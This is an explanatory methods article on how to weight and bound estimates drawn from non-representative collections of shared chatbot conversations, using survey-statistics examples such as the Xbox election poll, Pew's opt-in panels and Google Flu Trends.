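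The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025) collects the responses to Bailey. Sharon Lohr, a survey statistician, showed that three different accounts of who answers can fit the results of such an experiment perfectly. The method picks one only by assuming that the change in procedure affects supporters and opponents alike. Shiro Kuriwaki, who worked on the vaccine paper, agreed that the experiments help but warned that "no leverage comes for free". Andrew Gelman put more weight on adjusting for differences that surveys usually ignore, and wrote that even the *Literary Digest* could have been much more accurate if it had adjusted for its respondents' reported votes in the previous election. Bailey answered that the experiments don't fully solve the problem, but that the standard methods also rest on a strong assumption that most pollsters doubt.

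## Reweighting: what each method needs and what chat logs lack

Reweighting means counting some records more than others so that a collection matches known population totals. If women make up 52 percent of adults but only 40 percent of a survey's respondents, the analyst counts each woman as 1.3 people (52/40) and each man as 0.8 (48/60). Every reweighting method needs information from outside the sample. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, points out that random samples can be unbalanced too, but their designers can correct for this because they know each person's chance of inclusion. In a nonprobability sample, nobody knows those chances.

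### Post-stratification and its two assumptions

In post-stratification, the analyst divides the population into groups, called cells, and measures the trait in each cell of the sample. The estimate is the average of these rates, weighted by each cell's share of the population:

estimate = Σ (cell's share of the population × rate in the cell)

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many chats contain personal details, but the collection has too many information chats and too few writing chats.

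| | Information chats | Writing chats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Chats in the collection with personal details | 5% | 20% |

The unweighted figure is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percent. Weighting by the population shares gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20, or 14 percent.

The 14 percent figure is correct if two assumptions hold. First, within each cell, a chat's chance of entering the collection must be unrelated to whether it contains personal details. Second, every chat in the population must have some chance of entering, so that no group is wholly missing. Every method in this section relies on both assumptions.

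The first assumption probably fails for personal details, because people have a reason to keep chats that contain them private. Suppose people share writing chats that contain personal details half as often as other writing chats. The odds of finding personal details in a shared writing chat are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the odds among all writing chats are 0.5, which is one chat in three. The true population figure is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 22 percent. Weighting closes only 3 points of the 11-point gap between the raw figure and the true one.

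Weighting can also make an estimate worse. People might share writing chats that contain personal details twice as often as other writing chats, perhaps because they like to pass on wedding speeches. The true rate would then be 11.1 percent among writing chats and 8.7 percent overall, which is closer to the unweighted 11 than to the weighted 14. The collection would look the same whether weighting improved the estimate or made it worse.

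The second assumption fails if some people never share anything. Suppose these people account for half of all writing chats, and 30 percent of theirs contain personal details, compared with 20 percent of everyone else's. The true rate is then 25 percent for writing chats and 17 percent overall, but weighting still gives 14 percent overall. Chen, Li and Wu (2018) note in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* that the size of this error depends on how large the missing group is and how much it differs from the rest. Correcting the error requires separate information about the missing group.

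Post-stratification works well when researchers control the selection. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew 5.1 million pages at random within groups of websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They had page counts for each combination of language, text length, type of web address and how well other sites link to the website. After correcting for the errors of the software that detects AI text, they weighted each combination by its page count and estimated that AI wrote or edited text on about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026. Nobody outside a chatbot company has such counts for chats, and users rather than researchers decide which chats become public.

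### Raking

With several variables, post-stratification needs the population share of every combination, such as writing-related chats in Japanese with more than ten turns. Raking needs only the totals for each variable separately. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the first variable's totals, then the second's, which makes the first slightly inaccurate again, and repeats until the weights match all the totals.

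Suppose a collection has 100 chats, and the analyst knows that in the population 40 percent of chats are for information and 60 percent are for writing, and that half are in English and half in other languages.

| | Collection | Topic matched | Language matched | Topic matched again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, information | 40 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 24.2 |
| English, writing | 20 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
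| Other languages, information | 20 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| Other languages, writing | 20 | 30.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |

After three adjustments the topics match exactly and English stands at 50.2 percent. Another round or two would remove the remaining difference.

Raking does not change how the variables are related. In the collection, English speakers have two information chats for every writing chat and other users have one. The English ratio is still twice as high in the last column. If that pattern exists only because speakers of some languages like to share their writing, raking preserves the distortion even though every total is correct.

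### Weights from a reference random sample

If an analyst knew each chat's chance of entering the collection, the correct weight would be one divided by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A chat with a 1 in 10,000 chance would stand for 10,000 chats. Chen and colleagues estimate the chances with a reference sample, a random sample of the same population that records the same descriptive variables but doesn't need to record the trait being studied. For chats, it could be a company's random sample that gives the language, length and topic of each conversation.

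The analyst chooses a formula, usually a logistic regression, that turns these variables into a chat's chance of being in the collection. A computer then adjusts the formula until its predicted totals match the collection's. If the collection contains 3,000 Japanese chats, for example, the estimated chances of all the Japanese chats in the population must add up to 3,000. The analyst estimates this sum from the reference sample.

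As a shortcut, some researchers pool the two samples and have a model predict which one each case came from. That prediction depends partly on the size of the reference sample, which has nothing to do with how readily people share. Chen and colleagues compared this shortcut with their own weights on simulated populations of 20,000, using a nonprobability sample of about 500 and a reference sample of about 1,000. The unadjusted average was 28 percent too high, and the shortcut left it 14 to 17 percent too high. Their own weights brought it within half a percent of the true value when the formula included the right variables, but failed when it omitted an important one.

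Wu shows that inverse-probability weighting gives the same result as post-stratification when all the variables are categories and each combination has its own chance of inclusion. It is therefore most useful with many variables, or with continuous ones such as length. But a chat with a very small estimated chance of inclusion gets a very large weight and can dominate the result. Wu suggests sorting the records by estimated chance, dividing them into groups of at least 30, and weighting each group as a whole.

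Newer methods estimate the chances of participation with machine learning. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, use a model that adds up many small decision trees. In their simulations, it did better than logistic regression when the variables affected participation in complicated ways, but it relies on the same assumptions and needs the same kind of reference sample.

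### Doubly robust estimation

Chen and colleagues also combine the weights with a second model, which predicts the trait from the descriptive variables. The analyst fits this model to the collection, uses it to predict the trait for every record in the reference sample, and then corrects the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction in the reference sample + weighted average in the collection of (observed − predicted)

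Prediction-powered inference corrects machine labels in the same way. The doubly robust estimate is so called because it is approximately right if either the inclusion model or the trait model is right. When Chen and colleagues left one of four variables out of the trait model in the simulations, its predictions alone were about 24.5 percent too high, while the doubly robust estimate was off by less than 0.1 percent. The doubly robust estimate also did well when they left the variable out of the inclusion model instead.

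The name can suggest more protection than the method gives. Both models use the same variables, so neither can account for people holding back chats for reasons those variables don't record. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) tested a similar estimator for correcting a language model's predictions of how consumers would answer a survey. The bias stayed below 0.03 when one of the two models was correct. When people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given, the bias was about 0.23, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 percent of the time. The same problem arises when users keep a chat private because of what it reveals.

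A chatbot company could supply the reference information for these methods without showing anyone a conversation. Both models need only the descriptive variables from the reference sample, so a table of message counts for every combination of those variables would be enough. With 24 topics, ten languages and four length bands, the table would have 960 cells, and OpenAI's monthly sample of 1 million messages would average about 1,000 per cell. If the company supplied only separate totals for topic, language and length, researchers could use only raking.

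### The Xbox election poll

The first assumption is more plausible when the cells are narrow. Young women in Ohio who voted for Obama in 2008 are more alike than women in general. But narrow cells contain few respondents, and an average of two or three people is unreliable. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, instead predicts the rate in each cell from a model. The model estimates an effect for each age group, each state and so on, and pulls effects estimated from little data towards the average. The analyst then weights the predictions by the size of each cell in the population.

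In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used MRP on a poll that ran on Xbox for the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers wrongly pointed to a landslide win for Mitt Romney.

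Respondents had given their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote before answering their first poll. These variables combined to form 176,256 cells, which averaged fewer than two respondents each. Half the cells were for women, but the sample contained only about 24,000 women, so more than a third of all cells must have been empty. In those cells, the model had to predict voting intentions from people who shared some of the same characteristics. Wang and colleagues took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so a pollster could have done the same calculation during the campaign.

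On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who rarely play on an Xbox, the estimate was 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the 2012 exit poll.

This is strong evidence that a very unrepresentative sample can give a good answer, but the poll had an unusual advantage. Party, ideology and previous vote largely determine how Americans vote, so selection could do little to distort the results within a cell. The analysts also had reliable cell sizes, and the election result showed whether the method had worked.

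The same data also show how selection can create a false trend. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for party affiliation and found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates at different times, and little from people changing their minds. Analysts can't adjust shared links this way, because the links don't show which groups users belong to.

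### Pew's tests on volunteer panels

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested reweighting on a wider range of questions in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018). The researchers took more than 30,000 online interviews from the summer of 2016 with people who had volunteered for three companies' survey panels, and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys on subjects such as smoking, voting, household size and tablet use.

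They tried raking, propensity weighting (a form of inverse-probability weighting), matching, and four combinations of these methods. Matching pairs each person in a representative sample with the most similar volunteer and discards the other volunteers. They ran each method and combination once with only demographic variables (age, sex, education, race and region) and once with four political variables added: voter registration, party, ideology and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

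| Adjustment | Average error on the 24 benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Demographic variables, average of all methods | 7.6 |
| Demographic and political variables, raking | 6.3 |
| Demographic and political variables, best result of any method | 6.0 |

Adding the political variables cut the error by an average of 1.4 points. Replacing raking with a more elaborate method never gained more than 0.3 points. The best combination removed only about 30 percent of the original error.

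The benefit depended on how closely the variables were related to the question. For political engagement, such as whether people had voted, weighting with both sets of variables cut the average error from 22.3 to 10.6 points, while demographic variables alone cut it by only 2.9 points. The political variables made little difference to questions about families and slightly increased the error on those about personal finance. Before weighting, estimates of volunteering were also off by 29 points on average, one of the largest errors. People who join survey panels may be more likely to join things in general, a trait that age, sex and region predict poorly. Willingness to share a chat could be a similar trait.

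Larger samples were no more accurate, which is what Meng's identity would suggest. When Mercer and colleagues raked samples of 2,000 and 8,000 people with both sets of variables, the average error was 6.3 points in each case, while the calculated margin of error shrank from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points. The benchmarks are survey estimates with some error of their own. The study did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for every question, but MRP would have had to use the same variables.

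Chen and colleagues found something similar in another Pew dataset, of 9,301 volunteers. Using basic demographic variables, their regression, inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates were very close to one another. They then added more variables, including one on voluntary work that only one of their two reference surveys included. With that survey as the reference, the estimates of how many people took part in school groups and service organisations fell sharply, and Chen and colleagues consider the lower figures more reliable. The earlier agreement between the estimates showed only that the three methods were using the same information.

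### What chat collections record, and what they don't

To reweight chats, an analyst needs a variable that is recorded for every chat, is related to both sharing and the trait, and has a known population total. The table shows how far chat collections meet the first requirement.

| Variable | Available in chat collections? |
|---|---|
| Language | Yes, though software assigns it and mixed-language chats can get the wrong label |
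| Date | Often; ShareChat has it for ChatGPT and Grok but not for Claude |
| Model or service | The service always, the exact model sometimes |
| Length | Yes, unless copies or missing turns distort it |
| Topic | Only after labelling, with errors |
| Age, sex and occupation | No, unless the user mentions them |
| Intensity of use | Only if the records can be grouped by user, as in WildChat and some leaked databases |

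The variables available for all or most chats describe the conversation, not the person, but what people ask depends strongly on who they are. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. The share who use them for coding fell by 4.1 percentage points with each ten years of age, and was 60 percent among information industry workers and 29 percent among other workers. If people who share chats are on average ten years younger than other users, the share of them who use AI for coding will be about 4 points too high. Weighting by language and date would probably remove little of that error.

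How much people use a chatbot also matters, since the heaviest users in Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot logs asked about programming more often than occasional users did. Heavy users also have more chances to share conversations, but an analyst can't weight links by usage if the links don't identify users.

An analyst could have a language model guess the user's age or occupation from the text. The guess will be most reliable for people who mention their job or their children, and their chats may differ from the rest. The analyst would also need to know the ages or occupations of all the chatbot's users and correct for errors in the guesses.

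Donated histories are easier to weight because researchers can question the donors. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, for example, counting each woman about 1.4 times and each man about 0.76 times would match the donors to OpenAI's estimate of the share of women among ChatGPT users. These weights could not account for the occasional users whom the study excluded.

### Weighting by topic

Company totals for topics are the easiest population figures to find, but weighting a collection to them can't show how common each topic is. If an analyst weights ShareChat's ChatGPT messages so that writing makes up 24 percent, the figure from OpenAI's logs, the result will only repeat that figure. The shared links add no information about how common writing is.

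Topic weights can help with questions about what happens within topics. To match OpenAI's figures for mid-2025, an analyst would count each writing message in ShareChat about 2.3 times, each information message 0.70 times and every other message 0.94 times. This reduces the effective sample size by only about a sixth, before accounting for several messages coming from the same person.

Whether topic weighting improves an estimate depends on the trait. Users probably don't consider the programming language when they decide whether to share a coding chat, so the proportion of coding chats that concern Python may be nearly right. Personal details, embarrassment, jokes and impressive answers directly affect that decision. For those traits, topic weights correct the mix of topics but not the selection within each topic, as in the example where the true figure was 22 percent and weighting gave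 14 percent.

The labels can also distort the weights. If ShareChat's model left many writing requests unsorted, the analyst would give those messages a weight of 0.94, which is too low, and give the remaining writing messages too much weight. Relabelling the links with OpenAI's published instructions would reduce this problem.

### Matching the weights to the claim

Even a good set of variables gives the wrong answer if the totals describe the wrong population. Surveys usually weight their respondents to match all adults, but Zou's survey covered only people who already used an AI assistant, so Zou estimated the make-up of AI users instead. For each combination of age and education, Zou multiplied the number of American adults in the census data by the proportion who use AI assistants, estimated from Pew's figures. A group of 10 million people with 60 percent adoption would count as 6 million.

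The table shows how the choice of population affected the share of users who do most of their tasks with ChatGPT or Gemini.

| Weights | ChatGPT | Gemini | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 |
| Age and education of AI users | 58.2% | 25.4% | about 1,800 |
| All American adults | 52.0% | 30.5% | about 620 |

Weighting to all adults moved the ChatGPT figure by 6 points, far more than switching between sensible weights for AI users did. Only 72 of the 1,999 respondents were 65 or older, so matching the adult population meant counting each of them many times. People who mainly use Gemini average 42 years old, compared with 38 for ChatGPT, which helps explain why Gemini's share rose. The weights also cut the effective sample size by two thirds. Here, leaving the data unweighted would have been better than weighting to the wrong population.

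The first two rows are close because the sample already had roughly the same ages and education as AI users in general. The 58 percent could still be wrong, because Zou recruited respondents through Prolific, which also supplied the donors for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, and people who take paid surveys online may prefer different assistants than other people of the same age and education.

For chat collections, the population to weight to also depends on what the claim counts and the date it covers. OpenAI's totals count messages, so shared links weighted to them can support a claim about messages but not one about people. The date can matter more than the choice of population did in Zou's survey. Weighting ShareChat to OpenAI's July 2024 figure for writing would count each writing message 3.2 times, while using the September 2026 figure would count it twice.

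## Setting limits on the answer when selection cannot be modelled

Reweighting can't help when users keep a chat private because of the trait an analyst wants to measure. The analyst can still calculate a range that must contain the true proportion, starting with no assumptions about sharing and then adding them one at a time. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report such a range, even a wide one, rather than a single figure that depends on assumptions they can't defend.

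### What the links show without any assumptions

A topic's true share, *p*, combines its share among the conversations the analyst holds with its share among all the others:

*p* = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

Here *f* is the fraction of conversations collected, *s* the topic's share in the collection, and *u* its share among the rest. Outsiders don't know *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so *p* must lie between *fs* and *fs* + 1 − *f*. The width of this range is 1 − *f*, the fraction of conversations the analyst has not seen.

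Suppose an analyst holds 1 million of the 100 million conversations people had with a chatbot, and 10 percent of that sample concerns health. The share among all 100 million is then between 0.1 and 99.1 percent. Another million conversations with the same mix would change the limits to 0.2 and 98.2 percent. To narrow the range to ten points, the analyst would need 90 million conversations.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its population, so without assumptions the range for the infection rate was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent by assuming that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people, most of whom had symptoms or had met someone infected.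 The upper limit stayed high mainly because they allowed for up to 40 percent of negative results being wrong. Their figures imply that about a fifth of tests were positive, so with perfect tests the limit would have been about 20 percent.

An analyst can also assume a direction for the selection bias. If people share chats about their debts no more readily than other chats, the proportion of debt chats in the collection is a lower limit on the true proportion. For jokes, it is more plausible that people share them at least as readily as other chats, which would make the collection's proportion an upper limit.

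### The relative-sharing formula

To get limits on both sides, the analyst has to assume something about how unequal sharing can be. Take a topic that accounts for 10 of every 100 links, and suppose people share it five times as readily as everything else. Each of the other 90 links then stands for five times as many conversations as a link on the topic does. The 90 links count as 450, and the topic's true share is 10/(10 + 450), or 2.2 percent. In general, with a relative sharing rate of *r*:

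*p* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

If 10 percent of the collected conversations are about a topic, and people share that topic *r* times as readily as other things, its true share is 10/(10 + 90*r*). If *r* is 10, the true share is 1.1 percent. If people share the topic only a fifth as readily as other things, it is 10/(10 + 18), or 36 percent. The formula doesn't include the fraction of conversations collected, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many took place.

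This is the earlier rule that selection multiplies the true odds by *r*, solved for the true share. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* derives the same kind of shift for health studies where willingness to take part depends on the outcome.

The table shows the limits each assumption gives for the topic's share of all conversations, using the example of a collection that holds 1 million of 100 million conversations, 10 percent of them about the topic.

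| Assumption about sharing | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 99.1% |
| People share the topic no more readily than others | 10% to 99.1% |
| They share it between a fifth as readily and five times as readily | 2.2% to 36% |
| They share it between a fifth as readily and equally readily | 10% to 36% |
| They share it between half as readily and twice as readily | 5.3% to 18% |
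| They share it exactly as readily as everything else | 10% |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst who reports 10 percent as the share of all use has made the strongest assumption in the table, usually without mentioning it. Statisticians call the general form of this assumption "missing at random", and Manski thinks it is rarely credible except in an ideal randomised experiment.

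Whether such wide ranges are useful depends on the question. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested calculating the largest possible error from survey non-response, but Cochran later decided that the results were too large to be useful. A range from 2.2 to 36 percent can't settle whether health is a bigger use than coding, but it does show that health is not a negligible use.

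*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that caps the ratio between the highest and lowest chances that members of a population have of being in the sample. For a yes-or-no trait, a cap of 5 gives the same range as relative sharing rates from one fifth to five. The method also works for numerical outcomes, and Miratrix and colleagues applied it to 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority who had taken a university admission test in mathematics and scored 502 on average. If all Aymara students had taken the test, a cap of 9 would put their average between 410 and 591. Assuming that scores are spread symmetrically around the average narrows this to between 426 and 578. Analysts seldom have a comparable assumption for yes-or-no traits such as topic.

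*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) instead limits the gap between the average of the visible records and the average of the hidden ones. In its example, a researcher can see three of six values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), and the true average of all six is 0.417. The hidden values therefore average 0.73, so the estimated range contains the true average only if the researcher allows a gap of at least 0.63. Few people would allow that much after seeing three low numbers. A gap measured in percentage points also suits chat topics poorly, because five points is small for a topic with a 40 percent share and very large for one with a 1 percent share.

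### Choosing a range for the sharing rate

For topics with a benchmark, the analyst can calculate *r* by dividing the topic's odds in the collection by its odds in the benchmark. The table gives *r* for ShareChat's ChatGPT messages, with OpenAI's mid-2025 and whole-period figures as benchmarks, and for occasional WildChat visitors, with occasional Copilot users as the benchmark.

| Use | Share in the collection | Share in the benchmark | Relative rate |
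|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (ShareChat) | 10.6% | 24% to 28.1% | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Seeking information (ShareChat) | 34.2% | 21.3% to 24% | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Creative writing (WildChat) | 21.6% | 3.5% | 7.6 |
| Programming (WildChat) | 14.5% | 5.1% | 3.2 |
| Small talk (WildChat) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| Shopping (WildChat) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.35 |
| Travel (WildChat) | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.18 |

Nobody on the WildChat website chose which chats to share, so the WildChat rates reflect who visited the site, along with real differences between ChatGPT and Copilot. Rates for shared links should therefore come mainly from ShareChat, but two topics are too few to show how extreme the rates can be. A range from one fifth to five comfortably covers both ShareChat rates, as well as all the WildChat rates except those for creative writing and travel, and is a reasonable starting point for a broad topic without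 a benchmark.

The range of assumed sharing rates should be wider for a narrow topic than for a broad one, because a broad topic's rate is an average over the narrower topics within it. Suppose wedding speeches made up a tenth of writing requests, and people shared them twice as readily as requests that don't involve writing. The average for writing would still be 0.38 if people shared the other nine tenths 0.2 times as readily as non-writing requests. Applying that average to wedding speeches would be wrong by a factor of about five.

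A range of assumptions about selection is easier to judge when it is stated in terms of how people behave. Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, examine a method in which a number from 0 to 1 describes how far selection depends on the answer being measured. They work out what each value implies about the odds of responding, and find that values above 0.5 often imply unrealistic behaviour. Most people have no opinion about whether the number should be 0.4 or 0.6, but they can judge whether users would post a joke 50 times as readily as a recipe.

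The analyst can then report the value of *r* at which the conclusion reverses. For the claim that a topic's true share is above some threshold *t*, this value is

*r*\* = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)]

Suppose landlord disputes make up 2 percent of a collection. The claim that they account for more than 1 percent of chatbot use is false if people share them more than about twice as readily as other chats, which is easy to imagine because people like to complain about landlords. The claim that they account for more than 0.1 percent is false only if people share them more than 20 times as readily. If the analyst assumes that people share these chats between one fifth and five times as readily as others, only the second claim is justified.

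The same test works for rankings. Information seeking is more common than writing among ShareChat's ChatGPT messages, but the order is reversed in actual use if people share information seeking more than 3.2 times as readily as writing. The comparison with OpenAI's logs put this ratio at 3.2 or more, before allowing for labelling errors. The shared links therefore can't show that information seeking is the larger use.

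*The effect of COVID-19 vaccinations on self-reported depression and anxiety* (2021) takes this approach with a survey. The researchers knew nothing about the people who hadn't answered, so they could not estimate how those people differed from the respondents. They calculated how strong the selection would have to be to explain away the effect they found.

The range also needs to include labelling errors. If the topic's share of the collection could be anywhere from 8 to 12 percent because of these errors, and *r* is between 0.5 and 3, the true share is between 2.8 and 21 percent. With perfect labels and a share of exactly 10 percent, the range would be 3.6 to 18 percent, so most of the width comes from uncertainty about *r*.

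### Trends when sharing habits change

If *r* stays constant, it cancels out when the analyst divides the odds at one date by the odds at another. Suppose a topic rises from 5 to 10 percent of a collection, so its odds rise from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.1. If the true share was 1 percent at the first date, it was 2.1 percent at the second. The analyst can report that the topic roughly doubled, but not that it grew by five points, since its true growth in this example was about one point.

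When a common topic's percentage of the links doubles, its true share may not have doubled. If a topic goes from 30 to 60 percent of the links, and conversations about it are five times as likely to be shared as others, its true share rises from 7.9 to 23 percent, nearly tripling.

*r* cancels only if it is the same at both dates. In the first example, a true share of 1 percent implies that *r* was about 5.2 at the first date. If *r* then doubled to 10.4, the true share at the second date was 1.05 percent, and nearly all the observed rise is an artefact. If *r* halved, the true share quadrupled to 4.1 percent. The reversal value for a trend is the factor by which the observed odds rose, so the analyst can report that use of the chatbot for this topic grew unless people's relative readiness to share conversations about it more than doubled.

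Sharing rates may well have changed in 2025, when OpenAI introduced and then removed a checkbox that let search engines list a shared ChatGPT conversation. If people who wanted an audience ticked the box most often and shared more jokes than other users, the proportion of jokes among newly indexed links would have fallen after OpenAI removed the box, even if people joked with ChatGPT as much as before. Any difference between links from before and after that summer could therefore partly reflect the change in design.

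Deletion can create a false trend even if the design and the way people use and share chats stay the same. If users withdraw 5 percent of their links about embarrassing subjects each month and 1 percent of the others, 29 percent of the embarrassing links and 79 percent of the others survive after two years. In a collection gathered today, the odds that a link is about an embarrassing subject would be 2.7 times as high for new links as for two-year-old ones.

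An analyst can estimate how much sharing rates drift by using the topics that have benchmarks. OpenAI's published figures let an analyst calculate *r* for writing or technical help at many dates from July 2024 onwards. If *r* never changed by more than a factor of 1.5 for those topics, and a rarer topic behaves similarly, a rise in the rarer topic's observed odds by a factor of 2.1 would mean that its true odds had risen by a factor of at least 1.4. However, the rarer topic may not behave similarly. Collections can also show changes in opposite directions, as WildChat and Copilot did for information gathering.

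### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of changes to a platform distorting a trend. It used Google searches to estimate the proportion of Americans' doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The benchmark was the proportion that the CDC calculated from surveillance reports, usually with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best.

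With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms matched the flu data by chance or because they were seasonal. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google updated the model that year. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50 percent too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following season they were more than double the CDC's.

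The model's errors ran in the same direction for two years, which one season of frightening news can't explain, though such news can make healthy people search for flu. Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model.

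The model assumed that a given level of flu would always produce the same level of searching, much as an analyst of shared links assumes that *r* is constant. Once Google prompted people to search more, the model counted the extra searches as illness. Chatbot companies also change their products often, and new features alter what people ask and what they think is worth sharing.

The searches still contained useful information. A simple forecast from old CDC figures and the time of year was more accurate than Flu Trends. But combining the two and correcting Flu Trends for its recent errors reduced the average error to less than half that of Flu Trends alone and about a quarter below that of the simple forecast. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress that not all big data projects share the problems of Flu Trends. An analyst could correct estimates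 from shared links in the same way, using their recent errors on the topics OpenAI reports. But this correction needs official figures, which flu had every week and most of the uses that interest readers of chat studies lack.

### Comparing services and groups

Sharing rates cancel out of a comparison between services, as between dates, only if they are the same for both. In ShareChat, the odds that a message seeks information are 1.44 times as high on Grok as on ChatGPT. Sharing alone would explain this difference if the rate at which users share information-seeking messages, relative to their other messages, were 1.44 times as high on Grok as on ChatGPT.

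The dates could also explain the gap. The ChatGPT conversations that Yan and colleagues collected start 11 months before the Gemini ones and 19 months before the Grok ones. In OpenAI's study, the odds of information seeking on ChatGPT nearly doubled in one year, a bigger change than the gap between Grok and ChatGPT. An analyst could use the timestamps to repeat the comparison with only messages from December 2024 to August 2025, which would remove the effect of the dates but not the effect of sharing.

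When one group in a collection differs from a benchmark for all users, the difference may come from the collection rather than the group. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that practical guidance makes up 14.7 percent of Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8 percent of ChatGPT use worldwide, and says the Australian conversations lean more towards writing and self-expression. But if WildChat attracted requests for practical guidance only 0.43 times as readily as other requests, Australians who behaved like everyone else would produce the same gap. WildChat's rates for shopping and travel are lower still, and the site has a well-known excess of fiction, which counts as writing. Comparing the Australians with WildChat's other visitors would be a fairer test, because any selection rates the two groups shared would cancel.

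### Minimum counts and missing topics

Setting a minimum count, like showing that a use exists, doesn't require a model of sharing, but the records must be genuine and correctly labelled. Suppose a model labels 1,900 conversations as landlord disputes, and the analyst removes duplicates and reads a random sample of 200. If 170 are real landlord disputes, the proportion is 85 percent, and the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 79 percent. A cautious minimum is then 1,500 conversations.

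Staged conversations are harder to remove. A page on the chatbot company's website is better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can edit, but a user can still coax a shocking answer out of a chatbot to post it. Such a conversation proves only that the chatbot can produce the answer, not that anyone wanted the advice. For claims about why people use chatbots, the analyst should exclude conversations that look staged and report how many there were.

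A minimum count is usually uninformative about a behaviour's share of all use. With about 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, 1,500 conversations are a tiny fraction of a year's total. The count is useful when even a few cases matter. If 50 people received the same dangerous dose for a common medicine, the company should correct the answer, whatever their share of all chats.

The absence of a topic from a collection proves much less than its presence. If a random sample of 95,000 conversations contains none about a subject, the true share is almost certainly below 3/95,000, or about 0.003 percent. For shared links, the limit is roughly that figure divided by *r*, so if people share conversations about the subject a hundredth as readily as others, its true share could be 0.3 percent. If it made up the same share of messages, that would be nearly 8 million ChatGPT messages a day. If nobody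 shares conversations about the subject, the collection sets no limit.

Finding no examples of something in shared chats is better evidence that it is rare if people enjoy showing it to others. If a new version of a chatbot gave absurd answers to a simple riddle, users would eagerly post them, so finding none among thousands of links from that month would be fair evidence that the fault was rare. People are less likely to share chats about an affair, a debt or a cheated exam, so finding none would be expected whether such chats were rare or common. Even for the riddle, the analyst should first check that the search could have found such a chat, because the software that removes names or sorts topics may have hidden it.
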